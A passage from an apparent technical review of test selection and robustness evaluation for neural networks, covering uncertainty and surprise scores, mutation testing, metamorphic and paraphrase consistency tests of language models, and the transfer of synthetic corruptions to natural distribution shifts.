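Using the criteria also takes extra computation. The classification run with all three took about 265 seconds, and the corresponding run for generated text took about 7,700 seconds. Ren and colleagues report no time for random changes, so their results don't show which method finds more errors per hour.

Gradient-based attacks work better than DeepHunter when the goal is to find as many errors as possible. Yang and colleagues compared DeepHunter with FGSM and PGD on 13 trained networks and found significantly higher error rates for the gradient-based attacks (p < 0.001). This is unsurprising, because these attacks search directly for errors and DeepHunter does not.

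DeepHunter did find different errors from the gradient-based attacks. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks on images from those attacks, accuracy on DeepHunter's images fell (p = 0.024). Yan and colleagues had attributed this difference to changes such as rotation and blurring, which DeepHunter can make and the gradient-based attacks cannot. Yang and colleagues therefore restricted DeepHunter to changes in brightness, contrast, noise and individual pixels, but retraining on the attack images still did not fix the errors DeepHunter found.

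A car maker therefore has a reason to test random as well as adversarial changes to its photographs. It is still uncertain whether coverage should guide those changes, because Yang and colleagues did not include DeepHunter without its coverage guidance among the five methods they compared.

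## Controlled experiments on uncertainty, surprise, diversity and mutation scores

Neuron coverage is at best weakly related to the faults a test suite finds, so researchers have compared it with other scores. Output uncertainty and surprise adequacy are calculated for each input, and testers can use them to decide which inputs to label first. To judge whether a whole test suite is adequate, testers can use its geometric diversity and mutation score.

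### Output uncertainty

Testers often have far more photographs than they can label. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, point out that more than 49,000 people spent about nine years labelling ImageNet. They proposed running the network on all the unlabelled photographs first, then labelling the ones with the least certain answers. Their score is

DeepGini(x) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. If it gives both 0.5, the score is 0.5. The score equals the chance that two classes drawn at random, according to these probabilities, would differ. It is zero when the network puts all the probability on one class and highest when all classes are equally likely.

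A simpler score is one minus the highest probability, which gives 0.1 and 0.5 for the same two outputs. Neither score needs a label or access to the hidden layers.

### Surprise adequacy

Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced surprise adequacy in 2019 to measure how far an input's activations in a hidden layer are from those of the training data. The distance-based version, as Weiss and Tonella (2022) describe it in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, is a ratio of two distances:

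DSA(x) = a / b

Suppose the network classifies a photograph as a stop sign. Then a is the distance from the photograph's activations to those of the nearest training photograph of a stop sign, and b is the distance from that training photograph's activations to those of the nearest training photograph of any other sign. The surprise is a divided by b. If a is 2 and b is 8, the surprise is 0.25. If a is 6 and b is 4, it is 1.5, which means the new photograph is further from the nearest stop sign than that stop sign is from a different sign.

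Another version estimates how densely the training activations lie around the new input. Either version can also serve as a coverage criterion, called surprise coverage. The tester divides the range of surprise values into intervals, often 1,000, and reports the share of intervals that contain at least one test.

### Which score finds errors first?

The usual way to judge an ordering of tests is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For n tests, of which the network gets k wrong, with oᵢ as the position of the i-th error,

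APFD = 1 − (Σᵢ oᵢ)/(kn) + 1/(2n)

With ten tests and two errors, the APFD is 0.90 if the errors come first and second, and 0.10 if they come ninth and tenth. A random order averages 0.50.

Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with neuron coverage and surprise coverage on four image datasets, using two networks for each. They rescaled APFD so that the best possible test order scores 1 and the worst scores 0. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, DeepGini scored 0.984 and the coverage criteria scored between 0.023 and 0.658.

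The lowest of these scores are suspicious. Top-k neuron coverage scored 0.023, but the first 86 of the 10,000 tests reached maximum coverage, so all the others tied. Feng and colleagues describe ordering ties at random, which should give a score near 0.5. Weiss and Tonella measured 49.75% for the same criterion on MNIST. Coverage therefore seems about as useful as a random order here, rather than far worse.

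Weiss and Tonella repeated the comparison with new code and 39 scoring methods. They used 100 training runs for each of four tasks because chance during training can affect the results. They also replaced the original study's adversarial examples with corrupted inputs, such as blurred images and texts with typing errors. DeepGini easily detects adversarial examples made with only the smallest change needed for an error, because the correct class tends to keep a high probability.

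The table shows some of their APFD results. In each cell, the first figure is for the original test set and the second for the same set with corrupted inputs added. The film reviews come from IMDb, and the model classifies them as positive or negative.

| Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 38.6% / 45.0% | 48.6% / 46.5% | 26.5% / 30.8% |
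| Distance-based surprise | 92.5% / 69.7% | 61.2% / 57.9% | 66.2% / 65.2% |
| DeepGini | 98.2% / 87.8% | 70.9% / 68.9% | 73.5% / 68.9% |
| One minus highest probability | 98.2% / 88.1% | 70.8% / 68.8% | 73.5% / 68.9% |

DeepGini clearly beat neuron coverage and surprise, but it did no better than one minus the highest class probability. The two scores had to tie on film reviews, which were sorted into only two classes. With two classes, DeepGini equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the higher probability, so both scores always rank the tests in the same order.

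The CIFAR-10 results are better than they look, because a perfect order scores 1 − k/(2n) by the formula above, which is about 85% for networks that misclassify 31% of the images.

On film reviews, ranking by neuron coverage did much worse than chance. Reversing the ranking, so that reviews with the lowest coverage were labelled first, would have scored about 73%, almost the same as DeepGini, but a tester could not have known in advance to do this.

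The uncertainty scores were also much faster. Ordering an MNIST test set took less than two seconds with DeepGini, 11 seconds with neuron coverage and more than 17 minutes with distance-based surprise.

The benefit for retraining is less certain. Feng and colleagues retrained networks on the top 10% of a set of adversarial examples, ranked by DeepGini or by coverage. Average accuracy on other adversarial examples reached 96% with DeepGini and 83% to 85% with coverage. Weiss and Tonella added a comparison with randomly chosen inputs, over which DeepGini's advantage was only 0.07 to 0.17 percentage points on the original test data and 0.37 to 1.30 points with corrupted inputs.

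### Geometric diversity

A tester who labels the 500 most uncertain photographs may get 500 pictures of much the same thing. Geometric diversity measures how varied a set is. VGG-16, an image network trained on ImageNet, first turns each image into a list of features, which the tester rescales to run from 0 to 1. These lists form the rows of a matrix V, and the score is

G = det(V · Vᵀ)

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape the rows span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), G is 1. If the second image has features (0.9, 0.1), G falls to 0.01. For two identical images, G is zero. A tester must therefore remove duplicates first, and the set must contain fewer images than features.

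Aghababaeyan and colleagues found at most a weak link between coverage and faults, but in the same experiment geometric diversity correlated positively with the number of faults. They conclude that geometric diversity far outperforms coverage and takes less computation.

Part of this correlation may come from the method, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues also used VGG-16 features to group misclassified images into faults. A test set whose images are far apart in these features tends to include images from more groups, even if some groups don't represent separate faults. Their retraining check supports this grouping to some extent, but a second feature network would have been a fairer test.

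Geometric diversity depends only on the images, so a tester can calculate it without running the classifier. The score is therefore the same for every classifier, whether it handles snow perfectly or fails on it.

### Mutation scores

In mutation testing, the tester makes many slightly altered copies of a model, called mutants, and checks how many of them the test suite detects. The alteration might be adding noise to some weights, switching off a few neurons or duplicating a layer. A test detects a mutant if the original model classifies the test input correctly and the mutant does not. If the tests have no labels, any difference between the two models' predictions counts as a detection.

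Some tools instead imitate developers' mistakes by altering the training data or training program and then retraining the network. This is more realistic but much slower. For one small digit-recognition network, *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) reports that the process took more than 123 hours with retrained mutants and less than 49 minutes with directly altered ones.

The mutation score depends heavily on how the tester calculates it. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give an example with two mutants and four images, which show the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7. The first mutant misclassifies the first two images, and the second misclassifies all four.

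- The standard score is the share of mutants that at least one test detects. Both mutants count, so the score is 100%.
- The class-based score counts the digits each mutant misreads. The first mutant misreads two of the ten possible digits and the second misreads three, so the score is 5/20, or 25%.
- The average score is the mean share of mutants that each test detects. The first two images detect both mutants and the others detect one, so the score is 75%.

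### Predicting fault detection with TEASMA

TEASMA uses such a score to predict what share of a model's faults an unlabelled test set will reveal. It works in four steps:

1. It groups the misclassified training images into clusters and treats each cluster as a fault.
2. It draws many subsets of different sizes from the training data and records each subset's mutation score and the share of faults it reveals.
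3. It fits a curve or a decision tree that predicts the share of faults from the score.
4. It calculates the score of the new test set and reads off the prediction, with a margin of error.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested the method on eight combinations of network and image dataset, including ImageNet. With the class-based mutation score, the root mean square error of the prediction was 0.09, so a prediction of 0.80 might typically mean a true share between about 0.7 and 0.9. The error was 0.17 with distance-based surprise coverage and 0.18 with input distribution coverage, which measures how many combinations of image features the tests include. Using mutation scores took roughly five times as long as distance-based surprise coverage.

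The fitting step is essential because the same raw mutation score can correspond to different shares of the faults in different models. A score of 0.8 corresponded to 20% of the faults for a network that reads house numbers and 80% for one that classifies clothing.

The size of the test sets probably explains much of these results. On the training data, the class-based score had a rank correlation of at least 0.98 with the share of faults revealed, and the three distribution-based coverage measures in the study did equally well. But larger subsets have higher scores on all these measures and contain more faults. The average mutation score had a correlation below 0.1, which Abbasishahkoo and colleagues attribute to the fact that it doesn't grow with the number of tests.

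A test set of 1,000 photographs will usually reveal more faults than one of 100. To show that mutants add information beyond test set size, an experiment would need to compare test sets of equal size, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did, or include size alone as a baseline predictor. Size was not among the four measures in the TEASMA comparison.

TEASMA also assumes that the training and test data have similar distributions. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues assigned each misclassified test image to the nearest fault found in training, and left out faults that no test image revealed. A predicted share of 100% therefore covers only the faults that the benchmark can reveal. If neither the training nor the test photographs include snow, a fault that appears only in snow doesn't lower the prediction.

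### Confident errors

Choosing tests by uncertainty fails when the model is confidently wrong. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a network may give a wrong class a clearly higher probability than the right one, and DeepGini then ranks that test near the bottom.

Suppose a classifier has learned to read snow-covered stop signs as "yield" with a probability of 0.98, which gives them a DeepGini score of about 0.04. The car maker has 10,000 unlabelled photographs, including 40 of these signs. The classifier is uncertain about another 700 photographs and misreads 200 of them. It reads all the other photographs correctly. If the car maker labels the 500 photographs with the highest DeepGini scores, all 500 will come from the uncertain group. About 140 will be errors, but none will show a snow-covered stop sign. A random sample of 500 would contain only about 12 errors, but would have an 87%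 chance of including at least one of these signs.

In this example, the method also uses about 360 labels on inputs that the network classifies correctly but with uncertainty. Surprise adequacy may do better on the snowy signs if they produce unusual activations. But the network may represent them much like real yield signs, in which case their surprise scores would be low too.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) examines when 11 selection methods fail. It notes that earlier promising results came only from simple settings, such as a benchmark's original test data. The journal version, *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks* (2025), also reports that methods that choose a small sample to estimate a model's accuracy can do worse than random selection if the tester takes activations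 from an unsuitable layer.

Newer methods combine uncertainty with diversity. *DeepGD* (2023) does this partly because a poorly trained model's outputs, and therefore its uncertainty scores, are unreliable. *SETS* (2026) also combines the two but aims to run faster than earlier methods. Adding diversity can help a tester avoid choosing 500 similar photographs, but a method that still favours uncertain answers can miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

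### Benchmark errors and failures in use

Most of these experiments count misclassified benchmark inputs. Weiss and Tonella treat every misclassified input as a separate fault, which favours methods that find many errors with the same cause. Aghababaeyan et al. and TEASMA count clusters of these inputs instead, but they can find only faults that cause errors in the benchmark images.

The errors may also differ from failures in use. Weiss and Tonella used corrupted inputs that are more realistic than adversarial examples, but they chose the types of corruption and how often each occurred. They also point out that a model's error doesn't always make the whole system fail. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for covering too few kinds of unfamiliar input and for often testing only how well a method finds errors.

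Like tests chosen for coverage, tests chosen by uncertainty give a misleading failure rate. In the example above, the classifier misclassifies 2.4% of all photographs but about 29% of those DeepGini chose.

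## Do inconsistent answers mark real errors?

Choosing tests by uncertainty misses errors that a model makes with high confidence. Consistency checks can catch some of these, because a model may confidently give different answers to a question and its paraphrase. If the question has only one right answer and the paraphrase keeps its meaning, at least one of the answers is wrong.

Conflicting answers cannot all be right, so they set a minimum error rate. If a model gives its most common answer to six of ten paraphrases, at least four of its answers are wrong, whichever answer is right. If it contradicts itself on 18% of pairs of questions, at least 9% of its answers are wrong. The actual error rate can be higher, because a model can repeat the same mistake. The minimum holds only if every paraphrase keeps the meaning and the tester can recognise when two answers mean the same thing. Both conditions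 often fail in experiments.

### LLMORPH's 561,267 tests

Terragni's group collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks and built a program, LLMORPH, that applies 36 of them. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, used it to test three language models: a November 2023 version of GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and the open model Hermes 2. They took 1,000 inputs from each of four datasets. The models had to answer questions about a passage, judge whether one sentence follows from another, rate the sentiment of a text, and name the relation between two people or things. This produced 561,267 tests, most of which compared a model's answer to an original input with its answer to a changed version.

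In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) give an example from GPT-4o. The model received the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and a question about which features glaciers form. The prompt told it to use only this sentence and to write "unknown" if it could not answer. It wrote "unknown" for the original input and "cirque" after LLMORPH added random spaces. The researchers count "unknown" as correct. Glaciers do carve cirques, so "cirque" is wrong only because of the instruction. Either way, the extra spaces shouldn't have changed the answer.

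On average, the models violated the relations in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate at 14%, followed by Llama 3.1 at 18% and Hermes 2 at 21%. The rates varied much more between relations than between models. If one statement implies a second and the second implies a third, a model should not classify the first as contradicting the third, and the models almost never did. But if Anna is Paul's mother in a text, swapping the two names in the question should change the answer from "mother" to "son". The models violated this kind of relation in 80% of tests.

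### Why many violations are false alarms

To find out how many violations were real errors, Cho and colleagues inspected about three from each combination of model, task and relation. They give the total inspected as 967 in their results section and 937 in their introduction. About 62% were real errors, and the rest were false alarms. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Earlier studies of metamorphic testing on language tasks reported false-alarm rates between 0% and 57%, so the problem is not specific to large language models.

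The sample weights every combination equally, however many violations each produced, so the share of real errors among all violations could differ from the sample's. If it were also 62%, about 11% of all tests would have revealed a real error.

The most common cause of false alarms was that LLMORPH changed the input too much or too little. For example, it misspelled "What is the capital of Chile?" as "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a person might not understand either. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review keeps the meaning roughly the same but may justify a higher sentiment score. Other relations require a different answer after the change, so a change that is too small to matter causes a false alarm. For harder changes such as paraphrasing, LLMORPH used Hermes 2, and the researchers did not formally check its output.

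Comparing the answers caused further false alarms. For free text, LLMORPH treated two answers as equivalent if their embedding similarity was above 0.8. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because it failed to match "unknown" with another reply that meant the same. In the relation-naming task, 24% occurred because two different answers were both right. Charles II, for example, was both the son and the successor of Charles I. The researchers had set the similarity thresholds to keep 75% of the real errors in a trial set, so LLMORPH probably missed some too.

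Repeating a test doesn't separate real errors from false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 violating tests nine more times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, because the models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Among the violations inspected by hand, 21% of the real errors recurred in every run, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad change in the input. The bad change is present in every run, so a violation that always recurs may still be a false alarm.

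All three models are old. Newer ones probably make fewer real errors on these tasks, but some misspellings will still make a question unreadable, so the share of false alarms could rise. Suppose 1,000 tests of an old model produce 110 real errors and 70 false alarms. If a new model makes a third as many real errors and the number of false alarms stays the same, almost two thirds of its violations will be false. The study shows no such trend, since the share of real errors was similar for all three models.

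### Comparison with labelled tests

The four datasets came with labels, so Cho and colleagues could check whether the original answer was right. In about 53% of tests, the original answer was right and the model satisfied the relation. In 27%, only the label revealed an error, in 11% only a violated relation did, and in 10% both did. Labels exposed more errors, but metamorphic testing found some that they missed, typically in the answer to the changed input. The 11% includes false alarms, so the share of tests in which only metamorphic testing found a real error is smaller.

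The results for each task suggest that violations hardly help a tester without labels find the questions a model gets wrong. The last two columns of the table are calculated from rounded shares in the study, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

| Task | Tests that violated the relation | Original answer wrong, relation violated | Original answer wrong, relation satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
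| Questions about a passage | 12% | 25% | 24% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 17% | 32% | 28% |
| Sentiment | 25% | 19% | 18% |
| Relation between two people or things | 32% | 88% | 86% |

Within each task, the model's original answer was wrong about as often when the model satisfied the relation as when it violated it. A violation can still mean that the answer to the changed input is wrong. But a developer who labels only the questions with violations, as Cho and colleagues suggest, would find only slightly more wrong original answers than by choosing questions at random.

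The error rates in the last row are partly an artefact of the labelling. Several relations can be correct for the same pair, but the researchers picked one at random as the label, so a model could give a valid answer and still be marked wrong.

Violations also greatly understate the number of errors. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the models violated the relations in 17% of tests. If none of these were false alarms, at least 8.5% of answers would be wrong. According to the labels, 29% of the original answers were wrong. The tests missed most of these errors because the models made a compatible error on the changed input.

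### Reworded benchmark questions

Paraphrasing a benchmark's questions shows how much its scores depend on the wording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They tested 34 models, ranging from 560 million to more than 70 billion parameters. On average, the models gave the same answer to all six wordings for 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

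Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school and university subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored lower, five stayed about the same and one improved. Across all models and benchmarks, accuracy averaged about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, although the two averages may cover slightly different sets of questions.

Rewording changed the models' ranking little. Kendall's τ between the original and reworded rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs of models kept their order if there were no ties. Such high agreement is partly to be expected, because the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87% and rewording is unlikely to reverse differences that large. Neighbouring models among the top five were only about one percentage point apart, so the choice between two of them could depend on the wording.

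Some of the fall in accuracy may come from faulty paraphrases, which Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked by hand. Their prompt also told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragments. One of the benchmarks, HellaSwag, asks the model to choose the correct continuation of an unfinished passage, so completing a fragment could change the question or give away the answer.

Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases more carefully and tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Average accuracy across all wordings was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Results on individual questions varied much more. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K as originally worded and averaged 89.7% across all wordings, but it got 15% of the problems right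 on some wordings and wrong on others. For the smallest model, Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters, this share was almost 48%.

Even these paraphrases contained errors that affected the results. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that both GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 accepted, agreement with the human annotators rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. They conclude that their findings hold under the stricter filter, and this is clearly true for weaker models. For Llama 3 8B, the share of problems on which the original grade differed from the majority grade fell only slightly, from 13.7% to 13.1%. But it fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 Mini, so a considerable part of strong models' apparent inconsistency on these problems seems to have come from errors in the paraphrases.

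A model may also have memorised the original questions during training, which would explain a lower score on new wordings. Lunardi and colleagues found a slight tendency towards this on older benchmarks, but it was not statistically significant with only six benchmarks. Faghih and colleagues object that models often fail on the original wording and succeed on a paraphrase, which memorisation can't explain.

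The two studies disagree about whether step-by-step reasoning helps. Lunardi and colleagues found that it usually raised accuracy by less than 3% and lowered consistency by about 7%. Faghih and colleagues found that it improved both in their tests of six Qwen 3 models. The newer result is probably the better guide to current models, because Qwen 3 has a mode trained for step-by-step reasoning, while many of the models in the earlier study could not reason this way reliably.

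### Clinical questions

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, nine of them adapted to medicine. They took 100 questions from each of two medical datasets, MedQA and DiagnosisQA, and had GPT-4o mini reword each question in ten ways, for instance by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday language.

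This design avoids most of the false alarms that affected LLMORPH. Entailment models first reduced the 2,000 rewordings to 1,776. Two language models and a licensed clinician then reviewed these, and 1,761 remained. The tested models chose from a fixed list of options, so their answers were easy to compare.

The models still changed their answers for 7% to 17% of the rewordings on average. Depending on the model, 15% to 37% of MedQA questions had at least one rewording that changed whether the answer was right. Reframing the question and switching from clinical to everyday language tended to cause the most changes, while expanding or shortening abbreviations caused fewer. Medical training didn't make the models consistently more stable. One model was also overconfident, averaging 90% confidence on MedQA but answering only 40% of the original questions correctly.

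These results apply to small models compressed to save memory, and compression affected some of the scores. For 20% of DiagnosisQA questions, rewording changed whether the compressed Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, compared with 12% for the uncompressed version. On MedQA, another model became more stable when compressed. Each dataset had only about 100 questions, so small differences between models are not reliable.

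### Consistent models that are often wrong

On MedQA, the model whose correctness changed least when questions were reworded was also among the least accurate. Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, and rewording changed whether it was right on 15% of them. The most accurate model, a biomedical version of Qwen 3, answered 72% correctly, but its correctness changed most often, on 37% of questions. A weak model can switch from one wrong diagnosis to another without its correctness changing. On the easier DiagnosisQA, however, the biomedical model was the most stable. Its correctness changed on 18% of questions, and it answered 77% correctly.

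Lunardi and colleagues found a similar pattern across their six benchmarks. More consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but more accurate among larger ones (0.79).

The researchers could not fully explain the negative correlation, but their accuracy figures suggest a simple reason. Four of the small models have identical scores on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, as one would expect if each chose the same option number for every question. Such a model is perfectly consistent but no more accurate than guessing. Among larger models, the positive correlation arises partly because a model that answers every wording of a question correctly must give the same answer each time.

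Refusing to answer also makes a model look consistent. The table shows Faghih and colleagues' results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. A question has conflicting grades if its wordings received at least two of the three possible grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted). The figures for unanswered questions come from a subset.

| Model | Correct on original wording | Not attempted | Questions with conflicting grades |
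|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 10.6% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 53.6% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 95.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.4% | 97.2% | 5.0% |

The two smallest models are the most consistent because they almost never give an answer. This may be sensible for a model that has learned few of the facts, but someone who chose a model by its consistency on these questions would get one that answers almost none of them.

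Evidence that compression makes models consistently wrong is weaker. Flouro and Chadwick argue that it can, because their compressed model repeatedly answered that the sun is the largest planet. But that example was not typical, since average consistency over 50 factual questions fell from 0.44 to 0.23 after compression.

### Consistency scores and failures in use

None of these studies links a model's consistency score to failures observed in use. Faghih and colleagues argue that inconsistency would be unfair to users whose dialect or language skills affect how they word questions, but they present no data from users. They expect real questions to vary more than their paraphrases, so they regard their results as a lower limit on the problem.

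Terragni suggests using metamorphic tests to detect changes. A company would run the same tests whenever it updated the model or the prompt and look for a rise in the violation rate. This is less ambitious than estimating the number of errors, and it works despite false alarms as long as their number stays about the same. If a chatbot's violation rate rises from 18% to 25% after an update, its behaviour has probably changed, even if a third of the violations are false alarms.

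Terragni reports no results from a company that has used language-model tests in this way. To check whether the method works, a company would need to record the violation rate for several versions of its chatbot. It would then need to compare each rate with the share of wrong answers that reviewers find in a random sample of real conversations with that version.

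## Does robustness to artificial changes carry over to naturally changed data?

Few researchers have access to records of real use, so most instead check across many models whether scores on artificially changed inputs predict scores on data that differ for natural reasons. The artificial inputs include blurred, noisy and attacked photographs, and the natural data include new photographs, tissue samples from another hospital and satellite images from later years. Most of the large comparisons date from 2019 to 2022 and cover image classifiers that are now old.

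### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard artificial test, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-C gives every model the same images, whereas an adversarial attack tailors its changes to one model. ImageNet-C therefore measures average performance on damaged photographs rather than the worst case.

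Some kinds of damage are harder than others. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates)

A model's corruption error for fog is the sum of its error rates in fog divided by the same sum for AlexNet, so totals of 220% and 350% give 63%. The overall score is the mean corruption error over all 15 kinds of damage, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%.

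A model can improve this score simply by being more accurate in general. AlexNet misclassified 43.5% of undamaged photographs and ResNet-50 23.9%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the additional errors that the damage caused, they found hardly any progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

### Effective robustness

The same problem arises with natural changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

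ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy expected of a model with the same acc₁ that was trained without any special method for robustness. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a line to 78 such models.

In their example, model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and model B's from 90% to 76%. Suppose ordinary models with 80% accuracy typically get 68% on the shifted data, and those with 90% get 80%. Model A's effective robustness is then +7 points and model B's is −4. A car maker should still choose B if the shifted data resemble the signs its cars will encounter, because B reads more of them correctly. Effective robustness is more useful to researchers, who can use it to check whether an artificial test predicts anything that ordinary accuracy doesn't.

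### Results for 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One natural test set was ImageNetV2, which other researchers built by repeating ImageNet's original procedure to collect new photographs. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but every model did worse on ImageNetV2. For ordinary models, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

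The artificial tests did little to predict effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which is how far a model's accuracy exceeds what its accuracy on the original ImageNet test set would predict. Among models with a robustness method or extra training data, it had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks. But even the most robust of the accurate models were only about two percentage points above their predicted accuracy, and a real relationship would be hard to detect in such a narrow range.

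No single artificial test predicted robustness consistently across the natural test sets. Brightness changes and blur were better predictors than most for newly collected photographs, but training on them didn't make models substantially more robust on those photographs. Training on much more data helped several models, though not reliably. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million images, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other was 0.2 points below it.

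Adversarial training improved effective robustness on one video set. Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst of several nearly identical neighbouring frames, and adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line. This test resembles an adversarial attack because both use the worst of many small changes. However, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than the ordinary version, so the gain in effective robustness was of no practical use.

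The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) accepts that robustness to attacks can serve as a proxy for robustness to some kinds of corruption. It attributes the poor match in other cases to the distance measures that attacks use, which don't reflect how natural data change.

### Where artificial tests do carry over

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They collected 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken, and every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. They also built ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, including paintings, toys and embroideries. Training on two kinds of artificially distorted images reduced ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. The model's error rate on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at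 about 8%, so better ordinary accuracy cannot explain the gain.

The two groups disagree more about the conclusions than about the evidence. Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R and put the same training method 11.2 points above the line.

Training on distorted images did little to help classifiers handle photographs from a different country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise types of business from Google Street View photographs of shopfronts, taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019. The table shows error rates for three of the training methods. AugMix and DeepAugment are the two kinds of distortion used for ImageNet-R.

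| Training method | Same conditions | Older camera | Photographs from 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 59.1% |

The older camera and the two-year difference had little effect, but errors roughly doubled in France, where buildings and shopfronts look different. Blurring or recolouring a photo of a Canadian pharmacy doesn't reproduce those differences.

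The closest comparison for a car maker is by Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, all trained on the same set of street photographs. They applied ImageNet-C's corruptions at medium severity to similar photographs and compared the models' scores on these with their scores on photographs actually taken in snow, fog, rain and darkness.

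The correlation was 0.76 for the average over all corruptions. Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.87), even though the images look different to a person. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.35), and changes in brightness predicted performance at night poorly (0.27). Artificial frost (0.68) predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

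These correlations use raw scores, so they may arise partly because a better model does better on everything. They support using artificial snow to choose between two models, but they don't show that it is more informative for the car maker than a test on clear photographs.

### Accuracy on the line

Ordinary accuracy is therefore the score to beat. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to test how widely it predicts accuracy on shifted data. They converted each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the function used in randomised smoothing certificates, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. When they plotted each model's converted accuracy on familiar data against its converted accuracy on shifted data, the points often fell close to a straight line.

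For models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, the line fit closely, with an R² of 0.98 (1 means that all points lie exactly on the line). Changing the network design, the length of training or the amount of training data usually moved a model along the line.

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simplified case. There are two classes, and the inputs of each form a round cloud of points with spread σ. A linear classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary at distance m from each centre, so its accuracy is Φ(m/σ). The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. With thousands of input values, a random direction almost always runs nearly parallel to the boundary, so the push has hardly any effect. The new accuracy is then about Φ(αm/γσ), which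 gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. If it is 0.7, an accuracy of 84.1% falls to 75.8% and one of 97.7% falls to 91.9%.

The argument fails if an attacker chooses the direction, because the attacker can push the inputs towards the boundary. That may be one reason why ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy under attack. The argument also fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues checked this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. R² was 0.44 with plain random noise and rose to 0.93 when the noise varied across pixels in the same pattern as the photographs.

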